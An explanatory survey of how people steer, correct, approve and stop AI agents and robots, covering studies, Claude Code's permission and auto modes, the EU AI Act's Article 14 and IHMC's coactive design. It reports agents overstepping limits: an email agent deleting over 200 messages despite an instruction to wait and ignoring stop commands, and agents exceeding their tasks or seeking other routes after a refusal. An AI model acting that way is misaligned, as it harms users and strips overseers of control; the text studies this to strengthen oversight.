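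An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, which is all the text available to it: the user's request, the actions so far and their results. It then produces a request to use a tool, such as "run the tests". Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model reads everything again.

A user can steer an agent by changing the text that the model reads or by changing what the surrounding software allows. Text can express almost anything she wants, but the model may misread it or give it too little weight. Software rules are crude, but the software applies them every time.

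| What the user does | What the agent receives | When it takes effect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the plan | A revised list of steps | Before work starts, or at the next step | The agent drifts back to its old plan |
| Sets permissions | Nothing, until it tries a forbidden action | At every action | Permitted actions go beyond the task |
| Approves single actions | A yes or a no | Before that action | She says yes out of habit |
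| Sends a correction | New text after everything so far | Usually when the current action finishes | Earlier work still rests on the old request |
| Takes over a step | A changed file or web page | When she hands back | The agent doesn't register what she changed |
| Undoes work | Restored files | At once | Effects outside the files remain |
| Stops the agent | Nothing, if the software stops the loop | At once | Work is left half finished |

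### Editing the plan

A plan is easiest to change before the agent starts acting on it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that shows the user its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. She can rewrite the steps or comment on them, and the agent does nothing until she accepts the plan. In one example, a user wants a charger for her laptop and the agent plans to look on Amazon. She knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one, so she changes that step and leaves the rest to the agent.

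Mozannar and colleagues measured how much a user's help improved an agent's accuracy on 162 questions that required web searches, files or calculations, with a second language model playing the user. The agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own. It answered 51.9% correctly with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, although it asked for help while working in only 10% of tasks.

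Some of that gain may not have come from steering. In 18% of tasks, the agent failed to give a final answer and the simulated user gave one instead. The simulated user was also unusually well informed, because it already had a correct plan for every question. The agent reached 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model but had no plan.

The researchers also watched 12 people each use the system for an hour to run three tasks at once. Participants often edited plans before the work began, and several said the agent then followed the plans faithfully. Ten changed something while the agent was running, with mixed success. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

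People can't put everything into the first plan, because they learn what they want partly from early results. *Cocoa*, a document editor for scientists by Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), therefore lets planning and work alternate. Either the agent or the researcher carries out each step of a plan. If the agent's literature search misses two important papers, the researcher can add them to the results, change the next step and let the agent continue. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, Cocoa gave people more control than a chat interface and was as easy to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week. These studies are small, and a scientist reading papers has more time to inspect each step than somebody whose agent is changing a live website.

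### Permissions, and approving one action at a time

A permission is a rule that the software checks before each action. For example, the agent may read any file in a project but must ask before deleting one. The options offered to the user are often too broad. If she clicks "Always Allow" when the agent wants to email a colleague, she may be allowing it to email anybody.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested narrower permissions with 16 people, who could set rules such as "only send emails to @acme.com addresses". They granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts.

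An agent can't learn from a narrow permission what the user is trying to achieve. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the folders they were allowed to use but did more than the practitioners had asked. Refusing a single action can have a similar result. Suppose an agent asks to delete a database table because old records are making a test fail. The developer refuses because she wants to keep the records. The agent has learned only that it may not run that command, so it may look for another way to delete the records. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted a third option besides accepting or rejecting when the system asked for approval. Woods and Sarter similarly criticized machines whose plans a person can only accept or reject.

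People also stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence on its own, since most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command.

Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

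The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells agents that are more useful when they run longer without interruption. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit. The low starting point also suggests that asking for fewer approvals would not be enough to make them effective.

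*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that the rise reflects justified trust.

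Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that users' review of actions played a part in 105. In 80 cases, the user had allowed everything in advance. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever the file contains.

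Developers have responded by making agents ask for approval less often. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex let a user approve an action once, for a whole session, or for longer. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code subscribers. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval.

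Auto mode also has some nearly hard limits. The classifier should never approve sending private code or passwords to an outside site, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users seem to move away from approving every action on their own. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

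Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which the same study found people interrupt more often. The group that reaches 750 sessions also excludes people who give up on an agent after a week.

Users most often interrupted the agent to correct it or give it missing technical context (32% of interruptions). They also interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because their requirements had changed (5%). These percentages are approximate because a Claude model sorted the interruptions into categories. Still, people clearly do try to redirect agents in the middle of a job, as pilots did with their flight computers.

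### When a requirement changes halfway

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a button to a hotel chain's website for downloading a list of the month's bookings. The agent plans to read the existing code (10 minutes), select the month's bookings from the database (6), write them to a file (8), add the button (6) and test everything (10). These times are invented and add up to 40 minutes.

After 24 minutes, when the agent has finished the file, a colleague mentions that the list must use each hotel's local time. The agent has been using UTC, the international standard time.

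The developer can stop the agent, delete its changes and start again with a complete request, or she can send a message: "Use each hotel's local time instead of UTC. There's no need to restart." The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends including the second sentence so that the agent doesn't throw away finished work. According to the handbook, a message like this waits in a queue until the running tool calls finish, whereas an interruption discards the rest of the current turn.

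If changing the finished parts takes 4 minutes, the options compare like this:

| | Minutes already spent | Minutes still needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and restart | 24 | 40 | 64 |
| Correct the running agent | 24 | 4 + 16 | 44 |
| Keep the files but start a new conversation | 24 | 10 + 4 + 16 | 54 |

The correction saves 20 minutes if it works. But the agent might change the times shown in the file and still use UTC to select the month's bookings. When a guest in New York books at 9 p.m. on 31 March, it is 1 a.m. on 1 April in UTC, so the booking would be missing from the March list and appear in the April one with a March date. The agent's tests may still pass if they only check how the times look.

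If the developer discovers this at the end and has to start over, she has spent 44 + 40, or 84 minutes. Let p be the probability that the correction works. Correcting is faster on average when

44 + 40 × (1 − p) < 64

which means that p must be more than 0.5. If she might not notice the mistake, p needs to be higher, because a faulty list could go on misleading hotels for months.

### Whether a model can absorb the change

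In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of this problem. They gave language models mathematics and programming problems, then interrupted their written reasoning partway through to insert a correction. In one problem, judges scored bands from 0 to y, and the correction changed the range to 1 to y. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction arrived late.

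Many of the failures came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model treated the correction as suspect because it contradicted the original problem, then carried on as before. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, stating that the user had verified the change, solved this on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but not on harder mathematics or programming. Absorbing the correction usually took less computation than starting again, as in the bookings example. The main tests used fairly small models with no tools, because the companies behind the leading models don't let outsiders insert text into the models' reasoning.

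In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 165 tasks on realistic test websites, such as a shop and a map. About 60% of the way through each task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed about 55% of the tasks in which the user added something. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, completed between 23% and 30%.

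One task was to compare walking and driving times to a university. After the agent had started, the user added that the journey should begin at Randyland, a place in the same city. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported times for the wrong journey. It needed to change both the page and its answer, much as the booking agent had to change both the display and the selection.

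When the user's first request was mistaken, the agents in the comparison runs, which never received the correction, seldom succeeded. The corrections therefore helped a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show how much worse the corrected agents did than they would have with the right request from the start.

Newer models still have trouble when a task changes partway through. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saved coding agents' work midway through a task and continued it twice, once unchanged and once with a change to the task or its surroundings. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, succeeded in 67% of the unchanged runs and 25% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1's success rate fell from 62% to 18%. All 17 systems did worse after a change, and late changes hurt the leading systems more than early changes did.

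These figures need careful interpretation because only a few of the 12 kinds of change were new instructions or feedback from a user. Others included a colleague editing the same code or a tool starting to work differently. The changed runs also had to pass extra checks, such as whether the agent had looked at up-to-date information before finishing. But some of the failures would matter to any developer. In one case, the agent removed a function that a colleague had just added, and all 39 original tests passed.

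Huang and colleagues also tried three remedies on five of the systems: they told the agent about the change, let it look at the current state of its work, and then removed the conversation from before the change. Removing the old conversation added the most improvement for four of the five. This gives some support to the third option in the bookings example, in which the developer keeps the files but starts a new conversation with a complete request. Even with all three remedies, the agents succeeded both with and without the change in only 11% to 18% of cases.

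None of these tests let a person check the result and correct it again. A developer who asked to see the March list could notice the missing booking and send another message. The tests therefore show the danger of sending a correction without checking the result more than they show what a person and an agent can achieve together.

### Taking over a step and undoing work

Sometimes doing a step by hand is easier than describing it. In Magentic-UI, the user can click inside the agent's web browser at any time, and the agent gives up control at once. She might choose a different seat on a bus, then tell the agent to continue. The interface reminds her to mention any changes, since the agent may otherwise continue as if the page hadn't changed. Operators of the SUPERMAN robot arm had a similar physical problem when their control arm and the working arm were in different positions.

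Taking over from the agent doesn't always solve the problem. Two participants in the user study found that a website's CAPTCHA kept rejecting the session even when they completed it themselves. Four others wanted to go back to a finished step, change it and rerun the task from there.

A developer can usually restore earlier versions of her files, but the agent's context will still describe the versions she removed. She needs to tell the agent that she restored them, or start a new conversation. Restoring files also can't recall a message the agent has sent. In one *SWE-Shift* case, a cancellation reached the agent after its action had affected an outside system. The agent compensated for that effect but still failed a check on the state of its files.

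Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Asking the user first makes most sense for these actions, which number about 8,000. Magentic-UI's designers sorted actions by how hard they are to reverse. The agent can always scroll down a page without asking, but it must always ask before uploading a file. The effect of clicking a button varies, so a language model judges whether the agent should ask first.

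### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of an agent called OpenClaw that was connected to her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had done well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 messages, by TechBriefly's count.

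Yue used her phone to send the agent commands to stop, but it carried on. She ran to the computer hosting it and ended its processes there. In a screenshot quoted by IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she tells the agent afterwards that nothing else had worked. These reports all depend on Yue's own posts, and nobody seems to have published an independent investigation.

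Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the context fills up, the software replaces older parts with a shorter summary. Her large inbox filled the context, and the summary evidently left out her instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she also said on X that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

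Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored the commands to stop that she sent later. Both her rule and her commands were text, so they worked only if the model read and acted on them. If the software had given the agent permission to read email but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done little harm. And a stop button on her phone that ended the process directly wouldn't have depended on the model following a command.

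### Grading agents by what the user does

Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe what the computer does and reports. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, instead grades agents by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can change the agent's work or take over at any time |
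| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails or reaches a risky step |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the agent's logs and switch it off |

This scale comes closer to measuring directability, because it specifies what a person can do during the work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also recognize the weakness of level 4 and ask how designers can prevent "meaningless approvals". Other organizations have started to use the scale. For example, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts it and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

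The scale still combines how long an agent works without needing help with how easily a person can redirect it, though designers can separate the two. At level 5 the user has only an off switch, but an agent could work alone all night and still accept a changed plan partway through.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's credit. Most coding and email agents fall outside this class. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

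- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware that they may come to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A stop button alone isn't enough. Suppose an agent is ranking 400 job applicants, and after 200 the recruiter notices that it is marking down people who took parental leave. She can notice this only if the agent's work is observable. She must also be able to reverse the rankings it has already made. If she stops the agent, the system shouldn't leave the first 200 applicants rejected and the other 200 unread.

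The Article is less clear about whether she must be able to correct the agent and let it continue. "Intervene" could mean that, but the text lists interruption as an alternative, so a provider might argue that it is enough to let her stop the agent and reverse its decisions. The requirement to stay aware of over-reliance may also achieve little by itself, because warning a recruiter about approving without thinking is much easier than designing a system in which she considers her four-hundredth approval as carefully as her first.

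These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the recruiter's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

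## How designers find and test the points where people must be able to intervene

Article 14 requires providers to let people intervene, but a designer still has to work out which parts of a job will need intervention and what controls would help. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a procedure for this. Matthew Johnson, a researcher at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), and his colleagues thought engineers had plenty of lists of what good teams do, such as watching for each other's errors, but little help in turning those lists into software.

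Designers using this procedure look for places where a person and a machine depend on each other. Sometimes the help is essential, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move something heavier. Sometimes it is optional, as when a robot may recognize a coffee mug most of the time but do better if a person can point to the right one. An engineer who asks only what the robot can't do will miss the places where help is optional.

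### From a list of tasks to a list of controls

The procedure has six steps:

1. Break the job into small tasks and list the capacities that each one needs, such as knowledge, skill, strength or time.
2. List the ways to divide the work. Each has one performer and one or more supporters.
3. Rate whether the performer can do the task reliably, can do it but sometimes gets it wrong, can do only part of it, or can't do it.
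4. Rate whether each supporter could supply something the performer lacks, make the work more reliable, make it faster, or not help at all.
5. For each kind of help worth having, work out what the person and the machine must be able to see, predict and direct.
6. Build the displays and controls, then go through the table again, because each addition can change other tasks.

Johnson and colleagues treat predictability and observability as separate properties. They use "directability" for machines directing people as well as people directing machines, so a robot that warns its operator is directing her. They want designers to provide just enough of each property to support the kinds of help the designers have chosen, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

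They illustrate the fifth step with a robot that Terry Fong described in 2001. The robot could drive around obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could usually tell from a picture, but to help, she had to see the obstacle, know that the robot would ask before going on, and be able to change what it did by answering. Fong's robot sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

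### A valve in the wrong place

Suppose a robot has to close a valve in a flooded plant while its operator watches from a van outside. Part of the table might look like this, with the robot as performer:

| Task | What it needs | Robot | How the operator could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the valve | Its position to within 2 cm | Sometimes wrong | Correct the position |
| Plan the reach | A path for the arm that misses the pipes | Reliable | Rule out a path she dislikes |
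| Stay upright | Many small adjustments every second | Reliable | She can't, because the link is too slow |
| Check the grip | A judgement that the fingers are around the rim | Can't do it | Judge it from the camera |
| Turn the valve | Enough force | Reliable | Tell it when to stop |

Suppose the robot's sensors place the valve 6 cm to the left of where it is. The robot will plan a good path to the wrong place. The operator can see the valve on camera, but she can't spot the error unless she can also see the robot's estimate of the valve's position. So the software draws that estimate over the live picture, and she notices that it doesn't line up with the valve. The software also draws the planned path before the arm moves, which shows her how long she has to intervene.

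She then needs a way to correct the valve's position while the robot keeps planning. If she can drag the drawn valve 6 cm to the right, the planner can calculate a new path from there. With only a stop button and an arm control, she would have to fix a mistake about the valve by taking over the reach, which the robot does better than she does.

The correction may cause another problem, because the real valve may be out of the robot's reach from where it is standing. The operator then needs to see that the arm can't get there, and she needs a way to make the robot step to the right. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a guide dog, which makes up for its owner's blindness but creates a new need to tell the dog where to go.

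The row about staying upright leads to no controls, but it shows engineers that the robot must balance on its own because the operator can't help.

### The Florida team in the Robotics Challenge

IHMC used the procedure in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition held by the US military's research agency to develop robots for disaster response. The first stage, in 2013, was simulated. Each team controlled the same humanoid robot, Atlas, and made five attempts at each of three tasks: crossing rough ground, driving a car, and attaching a hose to a spigot and opening a valve.

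The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful sequence of commands and playing it back. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the operator had no chance to, so the script often failed. In the second version, the software played one command at a time and showed the operator what would happen next. The operator could see a mistake coming but had to abort and record a new script to fix it. The third version let the operator change, repeat or skip any command.

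The team ran about ten scripts in each of its five hose attempts in the competition. Half ran without intervention. In an average attempt, the operator paused nine times to check the robot's work and corrected seven commands. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, and the team recovered each time.

The operator also used a drawn hose, much like the drawn valve in the example, and moved it 34 times after first placing it. For the arms, the operator nearly always dragged a drawn arm into position, which was much easier than setting each joint. Joint-by-joint control accounted for only 1% of arm commands, but Johnson and colleagues say that three of the five attempts would have failed without it. Designers who remove a control because people seldom use it could therefore cause some tasks to fail.

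Dragging objects also suits a poor connection. The tightest bandwidth limit in the virtual stage was 64 bits a second. According to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), the team compressed each position and orientation command into about 64 bits, so the operator could send roughly one a second.

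| Stage | Limits on communication | The Florida team's result |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, 2013 | At least 500 milliseconds of delay, with limits on data | First, with 52 of 60 points |
| Trials, 2013 | Alternated between 1 megabit a second with a 100-millisecond delay and a tenth of that speed with a 1,000-millisecond delay | Second |
| Finals, 2015 | Limits on data, with an hour for all eight tasks | Second, finishing in 50 minutes 26 seconds |

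One of the eight tasks at the Trials was to close three valves. The team expected full marks, but the robot fell. It had squatted to reach a valve, and the operators forgot to make it stand up before it walked away, so a knee they knew was weak collapsed. They had good controls for correcting the robot, but these didn't help because nobody remembered to use them.

### How much credit the method deserves

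The virtual stage provides the best evidence for the method because every team had the same simulated robot. The runner-up, Worcester Polytechnic Institute, scored 39 points. Its robot fell 12 times, as often as the Florida team's, so better balance is unlikely to explain the whole difference in scores. The Florida team's ability to try something else after a failure probably explains some of it.

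But the team had other advantages, including walking software that it had developed before the competition. Anyone who wanted to operate the robot had to practise a task until they nearly always got full marks, and repeat the test whenever the software changed. The team built extra practice courses with steeper hills and thicker mud. Each event had a co-pilot, who by the Finals was keeping a checklist of past mistakes. IHMC also calls the ability to restart one part of the software without disturbing the rest "a major reason for our success".

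Other teams arrived at similar designs in different ways. In MIT's system, operators directed a motion planner by adjusting models of objects on a screen (Fallon, 2014). MIT came third in the virtual stage with 34 points, so a design like this didn't guarantee a score like Florida's. *From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks* (Phillips-Grafflin, Suay and colleagues, 2015) describes a system for the valve task in which a team of operators used traded control over an unreliable link.

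The Finals are harder to interpret because the robots differed. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, could kneel and roll on wheels, which made balancing easier. The Robot Report describes the approach of third-placed Carnegie Mellon as similar to IHMC's. KAIST, IHMC and Carnegie Mellon were the only teams to finish every task within the hour, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*. So two of the three most successful teams relied on close cooperation between operator and robot, but only IHMC is known for this particular procedure.

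*Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* acknowledges that the schedule "limited extensive experimentation". Nobody gave the same engineers a different method and compared the results. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with their controls without the procedure, but they claim that other people can repeat it and check a design against it. The competition shows that the procedure is usable on a difficult project with a nine-month deadline, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure made the team win.

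The method has since had some use elsewhere. For example, Drake (2022) used interdependence analysis and simulation to develop requirements for a crewed aircraft that launches and works with a drone.

### Requirements and patterns that designers can reuse

Filling in a new table for every product takes time, so some researchers have written general requirements that designers can adapt. MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, did this because military buyers weren't consistently using research on automation. McDermott, Walker and colleagues explain in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* that they turned the research into requirements to make it easier to apply.

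The resulting handbook is McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*. Directability is one of its ten themes, and it groups the requirements for it under four headings. A useful requirement is specific enough to test, as in these invented examples for the valve robot:

| MITRE's heading | What a buyer might require |
|---|---|
| The automation's priorities and attention | After the robot has set off, the operator can change which valve it closes first |
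| The operator's privilege over system control | A command to stop the arm works in every mode, within half a second of reaching the robot |
| Constraints for solving problems together | The operator can mark a pipe as off limits, and the next plan avoids it |
| Choice of level of automation | The operator can position the hand while the robot keeps its own balance |

To adapt the general requirements, MITRE recommends interviewing at least three to five experts in each role. A system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would need at least nine interviews of about 90 minutes each. Some of the questions are about how people improvise. An experienced plant worker might mention that people sometimes close a valve halfway and listen to the pipe before closing it fully. An engineer filling in a table at a desk would probably never think of that, and would build a robot that can't stop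 with the valve half closed.

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines divide a piece of work. Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO, a Dutch research organization, proposed the idea with Johnson in 2019, along with simple pictures for representing the patterns. In one arrangement, the robot might propose a valve position for the operator to correct if necessary. In another, the robot might ask her only when it is unsure. The second saves her time, but the robot won't ask when it is sure of a position that is 6 cm off. With both arrangements written down, a plant manager and a programmer can discuss that difference before anybody builds anything, though they still won't know which one works better.

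### The dispute over levels of automation

Under its fourth heading, MITRE assumes that choosing a level of automation is a sensible way to direct a machine. Johnson has argued for years that levels are a poor basis for design. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) calls them incomplete and insufficient for designing complex teams of people and machines, largely because they don't account well for how team members depend on each other.

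Suppose a designer assigns "find the valve" to the robot and "check the grip" to the operator. How well the operator can check the grip still depends on where the robot points its camera, and how well the robot can find the valve depends on whether she can correct it. Johnson and colleagues cite the organizational theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who observed that treating work only as a matter of assigning tasks hides the problems of coordination. Changing the level of automation while the system is running doesn't solve these problems, because somebody still has to know what to change, when to change it, and how the change will affect everything else.

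Mica Endsley and David Kaber defended levels of automation in a 2018 exchange with Johnson and other critics, and wanted researchers to refine the scales and keep using them. Endsley argued that designers have to choose how much a machine does anyway, and that this choice affects people's workload and awareness. Endsley and Kaber's own scale also addresses part of Johnson's complaint by dividing a job into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. It specifies who does each, so designers don't have to treat "turn the valve" as a single block.

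Endsley and Kaber tested this scale in 1999 with 30 people doing a computer task. Automating the last step, carrying out the action, helped most while the automation worked but made it harder for people to recover when it failed. When a person and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone, which suggests that more cooperation isn't always better. A coactive designer could still use the table to identify possible help without building all of it, but she would need evidence from experiments like this one to decide which kinds are worth having.

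Filling in the table also takes much longer than choosing a level. A job with 20 tasks, three capacities for each task, two ways to divide the work and two team members needs 240 ratings (20 × 3 × 2 × 2), and someone has to use their judgement for each one.

Johnson has the better argument about finding controls, because the table can show that the operator needs to drag the valve, which a level of automation can't. Endsley and Kaber have the better argument about predicting how a change in the amount of automation will affect the person, since the table doesn't predict this. Neither side seems to have compared the two methods by giving each to a different group of designers and looking at what they built.

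### Measuring directability

Whichever method designers use, they have to find out whether the controls work. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, write that the human-machine teams under development for the US Department of Defense had never been through formal testing. No standard test of directability exists, but published studies have used parts of one:

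| Measure | What researchers have already measured | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Time and steps from noticing a problem to changed behaviour | Delft researchers timed drivers' reactions to a steering failure | Starting the clock when the person notices, and counting her inputs |
| Share of problems corrected without takeover | Johnson and colleagues counted corrections and recoveries | Reporting takeovers separately from smaller corrections |
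| Disturbance afterwards | Researchers have recorded drivers' steering forces, and US rules limit the jolt when an autopilot disengages | Using the same limit for every kind of correction |
| Success when the operator is busy | RoboFlag's designers compared teams of four and eight robots | Giving people the same fault with and without other work |

Intervention counts can be misleading, because seven corrections in one attempt could mean that the robot was easy to correct or that it made many mistakes. The Florida team's recovery from all eight failed scripts is more informative, but the published figures don't separate small adjustments from steps the operator had to do entirely by hand.

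Reaction times have a different problem, which is that they include the time to notice a fault as well as the time to correct it. A tester can separate noticing from correcting by telling the operator about the fault in some runs. If operators correct 18 out of 20 faults they are told about (90%) and 12 out of 20 they aren't told about (60%), they must be noticing about 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 67%, of the faults they aren't told about. This assumes that a warning doesn't also make people better at correcting faults, for example by giving them more time.

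Control engineers already measure the disturbance by recording how far a system overshoots its new target and how long it takes to settle. For the valve robot, a tester could also record how hard the hand hits anything, because a fast correction that swings the arm into a pipe shouldn't count as a success.

### A test with a misplaced valve

A laboratory could turn the valve example into a simulated experiment comparing two interfaces for the same robot. The basic one has a stop button and a control for moving the hand directly. The other adds a drawn valve that the operator can drag while the robot plans or moves.

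| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| Operators | 24 people, who practise until they correct four faults out of five with each interface |
| Task | Reach a valve 60 cm away, grip it and turn it 90 degrees within three minutes |
| Robot | Shows its planned path for 5 seconds, then moves its hand at 3 cm a second |
| Link | Switches every minute between the fast and slow settings from the Trials |
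| Runs | 12 with each interface, in random order; half of the operators start with each interface |
| Fault | In 4 of the 12 runs, the software moves the robot's estimate of the valve 6 cm to the left as planning starts |
| Warning | In 2 of those 4 runs, a voice says at once that the position is wrong |
| Other work | In one warned run and one unwarned run, the operator also answers a radio question every ten seconds |
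| False alarm | In 2 of the 8 runs without a fault, a shadow makes a correct position look wrong |

The test includes false alarms because an operator who can correct a bad plan can also spoil a good one. The full test takes each person at most 72 minutes (24 × 3), plus practice. It produces 96 faulty runs for each interface, 24 for each combination of warning and other work.

The computer records when the fault begins, every input, any takeover, the greatest force on the hand, and whether the valve closes in time. A correction succeeds if the robot's target comes within 2 cm of the real valve before the hand touches anything. In runs with a voice warning, timing starts when the warning begins.

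The laboratory should set the pass marks before anyone takes part. These ones are suggestions for the interface with the draggable valve:

- Operators correct at least 80% of the faults they are warned about without a takeover.
- The median time from the warning to a corrected target is no more than 10 seconds.
- The hand never hits anything with more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag.
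- The success rate with radio questions is at least four-fifths of the rate without them.
- Operators close the valve in more of the faulty runs than they do with the basic interface.
- In the 192 runs without a fault, they fail at most four more times than with the basic interface.

The designers would learn what to change from the pattern of failures. If operators correct the faults they are warned about but miss the others, the picture needs improvement more than the controls do. If they do well until the radio questions start, dragging the valve probably takes too many steps. And if they keep moving a correctly placed valve because of a shadow, the robot could show them the laser measurements behind its estimate before it accepts the change.
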